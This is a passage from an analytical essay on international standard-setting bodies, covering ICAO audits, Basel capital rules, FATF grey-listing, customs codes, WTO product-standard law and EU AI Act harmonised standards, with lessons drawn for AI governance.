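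The United States, which had also downgraded Thailand in 2015, took much longer to lift its penalty. It restored the top aviation safety rating only in April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Outsiders who control a penalty can keep it in place even after the international body is satisfied.

Kyrgyzstan took even longer to get off the EU's list, where its airlines remained from the first edition in 2006 until June 2026. As part of its effort to end the ban, the Kyrgyz regulator had suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Thailand probably acted faster partly because it depends in part on tourism and had far more traffic to lose, though two countries are not enough to establish this.

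Flight bans are also a better punishment than cheating in return, the only response available to states in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. Japan would have gained nothing by inspecting its own airlines less carefully in response to Thailand's neglect of Thai ones. Keeping out foreign flights does a country relatively little harm and may even help its own airlines by removing competitors. That benefit also tempts governments to exaggerate safety problems, so an outside audit against a standard that the accused state has accepted is useful.

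### Bank capital

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich countries, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. Earlier that year, the German bank Herstatt had failed while foreign banks were still waiting for dollars it owed them. The committee's decisions have no legal force. Its members make them by consensus, according to the committee's *Policy development*.

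The Basel Committee's best-known standard concerns capital, roughly the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In the early 1980s Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts, and supervisors worried that the largest banks had too little capital to survive the losses. According to the Committee, its members also wanted to remove the competitive advantage of banks in countries with lower capital requirements.

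A bank with a lower capital requirement can offer borrowers a lower rate. Suppose owners expect 10 percent a year on their capital and depositors get 3 percent. A bank that must fund a loan of 100 with 8 of capital and 92 of deposits pays 3.56 a year for that funding. If its home country requires only 4 of capital, it pays 3.28. Each government is therefore tempted to set a lower requirement than its neighbours, although all of them would be safer with a high one.

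In January 1987 American and British regulators proposed a common measure of bank capital. Other countries' banks needed to do business in New York and London, so their supervisors had good reason to join rather than wait for the two countries to impose a rule. Prussia had built its customs union in a similar way, one state at a time. The Basel Committee published its accord in July 1988.

The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. A simple bank might look like this.

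| Asset | Amount, millions | Risk weight | Weighted amount, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Loans to companies | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 |

The bank needs 8 percent of 600 million, or 48 million. If it moved 100 million from company loans to government bonds, it would need only 40 million.

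The G10 countries' large international banks were meeting the minimum by September 1993. Virtually every other country with such banks eventually adopted the accord, although most had played no part in writing it. The Basel Committee's minimum standards of 1992 had also given these countries a reason to cooperate, because they let a host country restrict or refuse a foreign bank if it was not satisfied with its home country's supervision.

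The accord's main weakness was how it measured risk. From the late 1990s banks could use their own models to calculate the risks of trading, and a 2004 revision, Basel II, let large banks do the same for loans. A bank needs less capital if its model produces a lower risk weight, so it has a reason to prefer that model. During the 2008 crisis many investors stopped believing the ratios that banks reported, and the committee's own studies later found that banks' calculations varied worryingly.

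The committee responded with Basel III, stricter rules it agreed on in 2010 and completed in 2017. The final part limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. If the bank in the table used its own models and calculated a weighted total of 300 million instead of 600 million, it would need only 24 million of capital. Under the new rule, the total cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the standard figure, which is 435 million here, so the bank would need 34.8 million. Regulators who let AI developers measure the dangers of their own models may need a similar limit.

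In 2012 the committee began peer reviews of its members' rules, and by 2016 it had reviewed them all. Some members resisted, and NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50* reports complaints that the reviews were too mechanical and that some of the standards were open to interpretation. But many members corrected their rules during the reviews. The reviews had less effect on members that did not want to change. In 2014 reviewers gave the EU the second-lowest of four grades, "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty.

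The 2017 package has tested the system more severely. Members planned to apply it in 2022, then postponed it to 2023 because of the pandemic. American agencies proposed their version in July 2023, but banks objected that it required more capital than the international standard did. The agencies withdrew it and issued new proposals in March 2026. These would reduce the core capital required of the largest banks by 2.4 to 4.8 percent, according to estimates in Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve was still preparing the final version on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

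Other members did not want their banks to face stricter rules than American banks. Britain postponed the new rules to 2027, and the EU, which applied most of the package in 2025, twice delayed the part on trading. Both cited uncertainty about American plans. One would expect such delays when a standard is hard to enforce, although governments have not abandoned the old rules. The new American proposal is also partly a retreat from rules stricter than Basel's, so lower requirements do not by themselves prove a breach.

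### Money laundering

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in a communiqué at their Paris summit in July 1989. Its standards are 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to check who their customers are. Members decide by consensus. Teams of officials from other countries evaluate each member's laws and, since 2013, whether those laws work in practice. Regional bodies evaluate most non-members in the same way.

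FATF updates two public lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan for fixing them. FATF asks other governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to countries on the blacklist. In February 2021 the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea, and the grey list had 19 countries.

Grey-listing does not itself restrict transactions, but it can reduce a country's access to foreign money. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates the effect on emerging and developing countries using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. Complete data were available for 81 countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list.

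Listed countries differ from others in many ways that could also put off investors. Kida and Paetzold therefore started with 2,842 possible control variables, including exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates, far more than an ordinary regression can handle. They used a three-step procedure based on lasso, which drops variables that add little to a prediction.

1. Lasso picks out the variables that best predict capital inflows.
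2. It then separately picks out those that best predict whether a country is on the list.
3. An ordinary regression estimates the effect of listing while controlling for every variable chosen in either step.

The second step matters because a variable that only weakly predicts inflows could still distort the estimate if it is closely connected with listing.

The paper found that quarterly inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5. In a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the loss would be $1.9 billion a quarter. The estimate covers seven quarters, from three before the announcement to three after it, so the total could exceed $13 billion.

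That seems too large to be the lasting effect of a warning. A government can be listed during a political crisis or after a corruption scandal, and the controls capture such events only indirectly. The method also leaves out the four quarters after the event window, although a simpler analysis in the same paper shows inflows recovering soon after the initial fall. A window of one quarter on either side gives an estimate of 4.8 percent of GDP. Only about 0.7 percent of the observations come from periods of grey-listing, but the estimate changed little when Kida and Paetzold artificially increased that share.

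Other studies disagree about the size of the effect, and some find none. Kida and Paetzold cite one study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect on bank flows, and another that found listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a newer study from the Inter-American Development Bank, compares inflows just before and after an announcement and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This method misses money that left earlier because investors expected the listing, so it could understate the effect. The true effect is probably substantial but well below 7.6 percent of GDP.

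The political scientist Julia Morse argued in 2019 that these losses explain why listed countries change their laws. In her account, banks and investors use FATF's list as a convenient guide to risk because FATF has a reputation for competent assessments. They move money out of listed countries, and the governments pass the missing laws to get it back. Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing. According to Kida and Paetzold, she also found that listing reduced bank inflows by 15 to 16 percent in a sample of 39 countries, 10 of them listed.

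The threat of losing money may not be the only reason for these new laws, since listed governments also get detailed instructions, technical help and bad publicity. But Morse's explanation accounts for the otherwise puzzling fact that many governments rewrote their criminal law to satisfy a body they had not joined and that had no legal power over them.

### Objections and replies

Critics say governments pass the required laws and then ignore them. ICAO's audits partly support this claim. The table gives average scores out of 100 from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

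| What auditors examine | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Western and central Africa, 2014 | Western and central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 82.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 34.5 | 61.0 |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6 | 63.1 | 34.5 | 48.5 |
| Fixing known safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | 28.5 | 35.7 |

Western and central African states now score above the world average for their laws and far below it for fixing problems that inspectors have found. States also neglect their duty to report how their practice differs from ICAO's standards. Over 60 percent of audited states have an effective system for telling ICAO, but 80 percent still have difficulty identifying significant differences and publishing them in the official handbook that airlines use. Improvements do not always last. In 89 repeat audits, scores rose 50 times, by an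 average of 21 points, and fell 39 times, by an average of 15.

A law is often a necessary first step, because inspectors need legal authority to ground an airline. Scores for inspection rose about as much as scores for aviation law. ICAO closes a finding only after checking the evidence, and FATF now rates results separately from laws because it recognised that countries could comply only on paper. Compliance in Thailand went beyond paper, since airlines there had to stop flying abroad until they had new certificates.

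It is harder to show that the audits saved lives. ICAO points out that there have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than there would have been if traffic had grown as it did and the accident rate had stayed at its best level of the previous 25 years. But ICAO acknowledges that aircraft and navigation also improved over this period, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those improvements from those of the audits.

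A second complaint is that a club writes the rules and applies them to outsiders. This hardly applies to ICAO, because almost every state is a member and has an equal vote in the assembly. In 2001 the Basel Committee had members from only 13 countries, all rich, but many other countries had adopted its standards. None of the 19 countries on FATF's grey list in February 2021 belonged to FATF.

Both bodies have responded to this criticism. The Basel Committee now has members from 28 jurisdictions and consults others before it decides. FATF has put some of its own members on the grey list, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. But membership still brings influence over the rules, and large members can sometimes ignore them with little penalty. The Basel Committee gave the EU a poor grade, but this did not cause the kind of losses that grey-listed countries face.

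The most serious objection is that banks abandon poor countries. A bank earns little from handling payments for a small economy, and a grey-listing adds to the cost of checking its customers there. It may be cheaper to end the relationship, which bankers call "de-risking". People who have nothing to do with money laundering then find it harder to receive wages from relatives abroad or pay for imports. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* found that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back after a country left the list.

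FATF replies that it asks banks to judge each customer's risk, not to leave whole countries. In 2024 it also changed its criteria so that the least developed countries are less likely to be listed, and gave those that do come under review two years to improve instead of one. The change should help, but it can't remove the problem completely, because FATF depends on banks to punish governments and can't control how much they punish or whom.

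### What gives these bodies leverage

ICAO and FATF can rely on outsiders because almost every state needs something that the outsiders control. An airline needs another country's permission to land there, and a bank usually needs an account with an American bank to make payments in dollars. A government can refuse the standard, but its airlines or banks then lose access to the network.

The penalty works less well against states that can do without the network or are too powerful to exclude. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it put hundreds of leased aircraft on its own register while they were still on foreign ones, which the Chicago treaty does not allow. The EU added 21 Russian airlines to its safety list, but Russia's airlines kept flying on its large domestic network and to friendly countries. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put the country on either of its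 own lists.

These bodies also depend on existing regulators. Their standards set out how a civil aviation authority, a bank supervisor or a financial intelligence unit should do a job that it already has, or that other governments expect it to have. An opinion article in IPS Journal argues that the Basel Committee works because its members are officials with roughly the same responsibilities, and that AI has no equivalent. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and these ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

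Governments could create AI regulators within a few years, but a network that every state needs would be harder to create. A developer can train and use a model at home without any foreign government's permission. The closest equivalents to landing rights are probably access to large markets, cloud services and advanced chips, which only a few countries control.

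## Customs codes and product standards in world trade, 1979 to 2025

A government that wants to control trade in advanced chips has to tell its customs officers which goods to look for. Customs officers identify most goods by the Harmonized System, a common code maintained by the World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body in Brussels. More than 200 countries and economies base their tariffs on the code, and it covers over 98 percent of goods in international trade, according to the organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*. Governments agreed on the underlying convention in 1983 and began using the code in 1988. The United States, which had long used its own classification, switched in 1989.

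### Six digits

The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading, and all six the subheading. The table shows where a processor and a server usually fall.

| Digits | Processor | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 85, electrical machinery | 84, machinery, including computers |
| Heading | 8542, integrated circuits | 8471, computers and their units |
| Subheading | 8542.31, processors and controllers | 8471.50, processing units |

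Countries can add digits to the six-digit Harmonized System code for their own tariffs and statistics (Thomson Reuters, *Understanding the Harmonized System and the upcoming HS 2028 changes*). The EU's tariff adds two digits and the US tariff adds four.

Six-digit customs codes can separate head lettuce from other lettuce, in an example from the European Commission's *Harmonised System*, but they divide processors less finely. Subheading 8542.31 covers both accelerators for training AI models and controllers for washing machines. A server with eight AI accelerators can share a subheading with one that hosts a small firm's website, while an accelerator on a circuit board may fall under a different code, for computer parts.

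The code distinguishes these products by type and function, but not by speed. Goods worth $3 million recorded under 8542.31 could be 100 accelerators at $30,000 each or 3 million controllers at $1 each. An official who knows the number of items could guess which, but a smuggler can misstate the number. Countries could add digits to separate graphics processors from other processors, but gaming chips would still share a code with data-centre chips. The United States therefore uses a separate list, based mainly on computing power, to decide which chips need an export licence.

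The common code also changes slowly. The next edition takes effect on 1 January 2028, after a review that ran from July 2019 to June 2025. The new edition contains 299 sets of changes and 428 new subheadings, according to the World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026). The main changes concern medical supplies, vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste, not AI chips. A subheading for AI chips proposed now will have to wait for the following edition, by which time today's chips will probably be obsolete.

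Countries that disagree about tariffs can share the customs code because it doesn't set tariff rates. One country can charge nothing on servers and another 20 percent, and both can still compare their trade statistics and negotiate over the same list of goods. Agreeing on a code is close to a pure coordination problem, because a country that invented its own would mainly make work for its own traders.

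Governments have more reason to cheat when they decide which code a product belongs under. In 1996 a group of WTO members, including the EU, agreed to abolish duties on computers and many other electronic goods. The EU later charged a 14 percent duty on some flat-panel screens by classifying them as video monitors, although they could also be used as computer monitors, which were duty-free. The United States, Japan and Taiwan complained, and a WTO panel ruled against the EU in 2010. The World Customs Organization can recommend a classification but can't punish a government that ignores it, so the complainants had to rely on the EU's tariff promises under trade law.

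### How a voluntary standard becomes a duty

Trade law also gives force to standards that experts wrote as voluntary. *International standards and trade* (Shepherd, 2020), a review for ISO, dates the first trade rules on technical barriers to 1979. These rules, known as the Standards Code, bound only the governments that signed, 32 at first, and a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* replaced the code in 1995. It binds every WTO member, and a losing government can no longer block a ruling by itself.

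Article 2.4 requires governments to base compulsory product rules on international standards once a relevant standard exists or is nearly finished. A government can depart from the standard if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, for example because of the country's climate. If the government follows the standard, trade law presumes that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and anyone who complains has to show otherwise.

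The best-known test of this duty concerned tinned fish. A European regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Peru caught a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food standards body, let sellers call this fish sardines too if the label added a word such as "Pacific". Peru complained to the WTO in 2001.

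The EU replied that its regulation was older than the WTO agreement, that nobody had shown the Codex standard was adopted by consensus, and that European shoppers would be confused. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru in September 2002. It held that the duty applied to old regulations still in force, that a standard adopted without consensus could still count, and that a regulation that contradicted the standard was not based on it. Peru had to prove that the standard would serve the EU's aims, and the judges accepted that a more precise label would prevent confusion. In 2003 the EU agreed to let importers sell the Peruvian fish as sardines with the species name on the label.

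The EU had to change its law because of a Codex standard that was not binding when Codex adopted it. Because such standards can become binding later, they are more useful to exporters, but governments also have a reason to fight harder over drafts, as one would expect from Fearon's argument about long-lasting agreements.

Governments also disagree about which standards count as international. The agreement defines an international body as one that is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. European governments tend to favour ISO and IEC, where each country has one vote. The United States argues that a standard from an American-based organisation can qualify if it was developed openly and is used worldwide. In 2000 a WTO committee agreed on six principles for such bodies, including transparency, openness and consensus, but did not list which organisations qualify. In 2012,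 in a dispute over dolphin-safe labels for tuna, the Appellate Body ruled that the group behind one label was not an international standards body because new countries could join only by invitation.

This dispute matters for AI because Kerry counts the IEEE Standards Association, an engineers' organisation with its own members, among the leading AI standards bodies, alongside ISO and IEC. A group of companies or allied governments would probably fail the test if it wrote an AI standard and admitted new members only by invitation.

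The duty also applies only to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services has a weaker rule, which takes account of the international standards a government already applies but does not oblige it to adopt new ones. Article 2.4 might therefore not apply to a safety rule for AI models, though it would apply to a rule for a robot or medical device that contains AI.

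Countries can also invoke national security to justify departing from shared trade rules. The technical-barriers agreement lists it among the legitimate aims of a product rule, and the general trade treaty lets a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security in certain situations, such as an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could check whether such an emergency existed, and accepted that one did between Russia and Ukraine. The United States maintains that only the country invoking the exception can judge whether it applies. When panels rejected its security case for steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, it refused to remove the tariffs.

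The United States has also blocked the appointment of new judges to the Appellate Body, which lost the ability to hear cases in December 2019. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has often been able to leave the case unresolved by appealing. Trade law can still embarrass a government that ignores an international standard, but it is a much weaker threat than when Peru won its case.

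### What shared standards do to trade

Trade law presumes that international standards help trade, but economists cannot tell from theory alone whether a given standard will increase it. A foreign standard can raise an exporter's costs, but it also contains information about what buyers in that country want, which the exporter would otherwise have to find out.

The economist Johannes Moenius tested this in *Information Versus Product Adaptation* (2004) and found that standards shared by two countries generally favoured trade between them. An importing country's own standards reduced its imports of farm products and other non-manufactured goods, as one would expect, but increased its imports of manufactures. In Moenius (2005), in *New Results from Process Standards Data*, he gives estimates from an earlier version of this work, with data on 14 countries and 471 industries over 16 years. In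 simplified form, the equation is

ln(imports) = *a* + *b*₁ ln(shared standards) + *b*₂ ln(exporter's own standards) + *b*₃ ln(importer's own standards) + controls

The controls account for the size of the two economies and the distance between them. Each *b* is an elasticity, the percentage change in imports associated with a 1 percent increase in the number of standards.

| Industry | Shared standards | Importer's own standards |
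|---|---|---|
| Food | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Chemicals | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Machinery | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Miscellaneous manufactures | 0.28 | 0.08 |

In machinery, twice as many shared standards were associated with about 11 percent more imports (an elasticity of 0.15), and twice as many standards specific to the importing country were associated with 18 percent more. In food, shared standards were associated with less trade. Moenius suggests that harmonisation can reduce variety, which may cancel out the savings from not having to adapt products.

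These figures show correlations, and reading them as effects would be risky because countries may write shared standards for products they already trade heavily. Moenius warns that a count of documents doesn't measure their economic importance. A German standard for the dimensions of horticultural boxes counts as much as one that a whole industry depends on.

In *Regionalism in Standards*, Chen and Mattoo (2004) matched EU harmonisation directives to industries and compared trade among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. Each directive raised trade between participating countries by about 32 percent on average. It also raised exports to the region from excluded rich countries by 34 percent, but reduced those from excluded developing countries by 16 percent.

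The same rule can help one outsider and hurt another. In an invented example, two firms each sell 20 machines a year in each of three countries. One country has a strict standard, and each of the other two has its own looser one. Then the other two adopt the strict standard.

| | Rich-country firm | Poor-country firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a design for each standard | 30 | 10 |
| Saving from needing one design instead of three | 60 | 20 |
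| Extra cost per machine under the strict standard | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Extra cost on the 40 machines affected | 20 | 60 |
| Net result | Gains 40 | Loses 40 |

If this explanation is right, developing countries should lose most in markets that had to tighten their rules. Chen and Mattoo treated Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands as already strict. Developing countries' exports to these three rose by 5 percent, while their exports to the other members fell by 22 percent. The journal version, *Regionalism in standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008), also reports that excluded countries may lose exports, especially where rules became stricter.

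Mutual recognition agreements that let a firm from any country test its goods once for the whole region increased trade with outsiders. When agreements applied only to goods made inside the region, outsiders' exports fell by 38 percent in the industries affected. An AI testing agreement could have the same effect if its members accepted each other's test results only for models developed in member countries.

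The direction of these results is more believable than their size. At 32 percent per directive, an industry under three directives would trade 2.3 times as much as it otherwise would. The EU was also abolishing border checks and other barriers in the same years, and the main estimates do not fully separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the directives. When Chen and Mattoo added a rough control for relations between each pair of countries, the estimated effect inside the region rose to 58 percent and the average benefit to outsiders fell by about half. They also checked whether governments had chosen industries whose trade was already growing, and found that trade in the chosen industries had grown more slowly than average. But they used past growth to predict where governments would act, much as Keller and Shiue used distance from the coast. Past growth could easily affect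 present trade in other ways.

Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, used far more detailed data on voluntary standards. They linked about 1.1 million documents, almost half of them harmonised, to trade in 1,250 product groups among 26 countries from 1995 to 2014. As Gross did with trains and steamships, they compared changes in two groups, trade covered by a newly shared standard and similar trade without one. For example, if trade in valves grows by 5.6 percent after a common standard and comparable trade without one grows by 5 percent, the estimated effect is about 0.6 percent.

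Schmidt and Steingress find that, on average, trade in a product rose by 0.59 percent after a year in which the importing country adopted at least one standard that the exporting country also had. This happened in more than 40 percent of all trade flows every year, so the effects accumulated. They estimate that harmonised standards increased trade by 0.30 percent a year, about 5 percent of trade growth, while tariff cuts contributed 0.06 percent. When they estimate the effect separately for each product group, the contribution of standards rises to 0.77 percent a year, or 13 percent of growth.

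Small exporters gained little from harmonisation. In French customs records, only firms in the top quarter by size sold more afterwards, about 1.1 percent more, and no significant number of new firms began to export. Large firms can spread the cost of redesigning a product over more sales. The pattern may be similar for AI companies, because a common testing standard saves the most for those that sell in many countries.

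The study's estimate would have been more than three times as large without a control for changes in the overall relationship between two countries. Chen and Mattoo's main estimates lacked this kind of control, so part of their 32 percent may well have come from wider European integration.

Schmidt and Steingress tried several ways to rule out other explanations. Trade in the affected products had not grown unusually fast in the four years before harmonisation. The estimate was similar, at 0.73 percent, for European standards, which national bodies must adopt whatever local firms want. To account for lobbying, they also predicted each country's adoption of standards from what its neighbours did. The estimated effect was then 1.4 percent, and about 5 percent outside the EU, though both figures have wide margins of error.

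Together, these checks make it likely that common standards cause some increase in trade, but they cannot exclude every other cause. A firm may lobby for a standard because it expects sales to grow next year, and past growth would not show that. Neighbouring countries may adopt the same standard because they all expect the same boom. Shepherd recommends studying particular standards with data from individual exporters, which would support stronger claims about causes, though the findings would be less general.

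These studies are even harder to use as evidence for "standards first". More than 62 percent of the gain that Schmidt and Steingress measured came from trade within Europe, and only 1 percent from trade among emerging economies. This is partly because 15 of the 26 countries were European, but most of those 15 also shared the EU's court and standards bodies. The larger estimate outside the EU suggests that common standards can help trade without such institutions, but none of the three studies tests whether more trade then leads governments to share political power.

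### Plugs and sockets

Exporters of electrical appliances still have to fit different plugs for different countries. About 15 types of household plug are in use, and most became established before governments seriously tried to agree on one. In 1986 the IEC published a design for a universal plug for countries with mains power at around 230 volts. Brazil and South Africa later adopted versions of it, though Brazil changed the size of the pins.

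The EU harmonised rules for toys and machinery but failed to do so for plugs. Its electrical standards body, CENELEC, worked on a common design in the 1990s and gave up. A later assessment for the European Commission put the cost of replacing sockets and plugs at about 100 billion euros, or roughly 450 euros per household, and the waste at some 700,000 tonnes. The transition would have taken more than 75 years. Many of the benefits were available more cheaply, because a slim plug from the 1960s already fitted most sockets on the continent and travellers could buy an adapter.

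Phone chargers were easier to standardize than household sockets because people replace their phones every few years, so old connectors disappear without anyone rewiring a house. The EU has required new phones to use the USB-C connector since December 2024. How hard it would be to reach a late agreement on AI would also depend largely on how quickly things are replaced. Companies replace chips and models within a few years, but national AI laws, and the agencies and testing firms that grow up around them, will probably last much longer and be harder to align later.

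## AI standards in standards bodies and in European law, 2017 to 2026

ISO and IEC created a joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, in 2017, when hardly any country had an AI law. If late agreement is expensive, as the history of household plugs suggests, this was a good time to start. By July 2026 the subcommittee had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

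### How SC 42 writes a standard

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and public agencies. A standard normally goes through these stages.

1. Members vote on whether the work is needed, and several of them must offer experts.
2. The experts write a working draft.
3. National bodies comment, and the committee revises the draft until it has consensus. ISO defines this as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so it does not require unanimity.
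4. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the result. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the draft still needs technical changes, members vote on the final text over another eight weeks.

If 30 participating members and 10 others vote, for example, at least 20 of the 30 must support the draft, and 11 votes against it are enough to stop it. The whole process usually takes about three years.

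AI can change a lot in that time. SC 42 published its standard vocabulary in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has since had to start adding terms for newer systems. In July 2026 it was still developing guidance on the risks of generative AI.

Few companies use the finished standards, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi's Oxford study based on 50 interviews with standards experts. One reason is that AI models from different companies rarely need to connect. Most AI standards are meant instead to limit harm or bring national rules closer together, and companies usually adopt them only when a regulator or customer pushes them to.

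### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The subcommittee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) calls it the cornerstone of the core international AI standards. An organisation that adopts it must evaluate and reduce risks, document its data, assess how its systems could affect people, and keep partners and customers informed. An independent auditor can then check this and issue a certificate.

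The certificate shows that a company has procedures, but the standard does not limit what the company's models may do. For example, one company might decide to tolerate one dangerous answer in 10,000 from its medical chatbot, while another might tolerate one in 100. Both can earn the certificate if they assess the risk, record the decision, put someone in charge of it and review it regularly. A hospital that wants to know which chatbot is safer still has to test them.

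### How European law uses standards

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives companies a much stronger reason to follow standards. It imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or keep a medical device safe. The duties are broad. For example, a system must be appropriately accurate, but the Act gives no figure. As in the New Approach to product rules, European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail.

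In May 2023 the Commission asked CENELEC and CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, to write these standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for them, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

1. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
2. The Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is now a "harmonised standard".
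3. The company follows the standard and declares that its program meets the matching requirement.
4. Authorities must presume that this is true. An authority that disagrees has to prove it.

Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity. As with toys, the company can instead prove compliance another way. Providers of face recognition and other biometric systems have another reason to follow the standards, because doing so lets them assess their own systems rather than go to an outside body.

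ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, but the Commission decided that its goals and definitions did not match the Act. An organisation can use the international standard to manage risks to itself, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people. *AI Risk Management*, in which Germany's standards body DIN summarises the draft European standard, states that the draft does not cover risks to organisations.

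In 2024 the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness together with ISO and IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee gave the special European context as its reason.

### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures they took that October, which they called exceptional. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If national bodies then approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and save any comments for the next edition. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

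The first, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work so that its systems comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published the reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow it gain the presumption of conformity only for the Act's article on quality management.

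EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard under the Act in late October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's researchers keep up to date. The European committee had published other documents, including a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, but these do not give a presumption of conformity. The draft on risk management was open for comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, which left almost no time to publish it by the end of the year.

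The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI part from the rest of the package to pass it in time. The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says the duties were delayed mainly because the standards and the national authorities that had to apply the Act were late.

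| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

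The postponement may have effects that last beyond these dates. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A provider that first sells its hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

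The EU could not produce the technical standards on time, even though it has a parliament, a court and majority voting. The experts had to turn broad legal duties into checks for a technology that kept changing, and this was a bigger problem than national vetoes. Their decision to write separate European texts probably added to the work.

Even when finished, the standard on AI risk may not settle how much risk is acceptable, which is the hardest question. The draft requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but DIN notes that it does not specify acceptable levels, so it has no equivalent of the cylinder for testing toys. Two providers could follow it and still reach different conclusions about the same danger, much as they could under ISO/IEC 42001.

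### Standards as part of the law

A harmonised standard is a copyrighted document from a private body, but it can help decide whether a company has obeyed the law. In one case, the floors and walls of an Irish youth centre cracked because of the crushed rock beneath them. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier, and the Irish courts asked the EU's Court of Justice about a European standard for such rock. The Court ruled in 2016 that it could interpret the standard because the standard was "part of the law of the Union", as Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* recounts.

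Two groups that campaign for free access to the law then asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 5 March 2024, reasoning that the public should be able to read such standards free of charge because they form part of EU law (Kanevskaia, *Is it really all about the money?*).

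National standards bodies earn money by selling these texts. DIN, for example, charged at least 173.40 euros for the draft on AI risk management. The campaigners' lawyers predicted that the ruling would force a complete reset of the European system, while CEN and CENELEC replied that their standards were still under copyright, according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024).

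In December 2024 ISO and IEC sued the Commission over its handling of requests for their standards. *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) records their complaint that the Commission had not consulted them.

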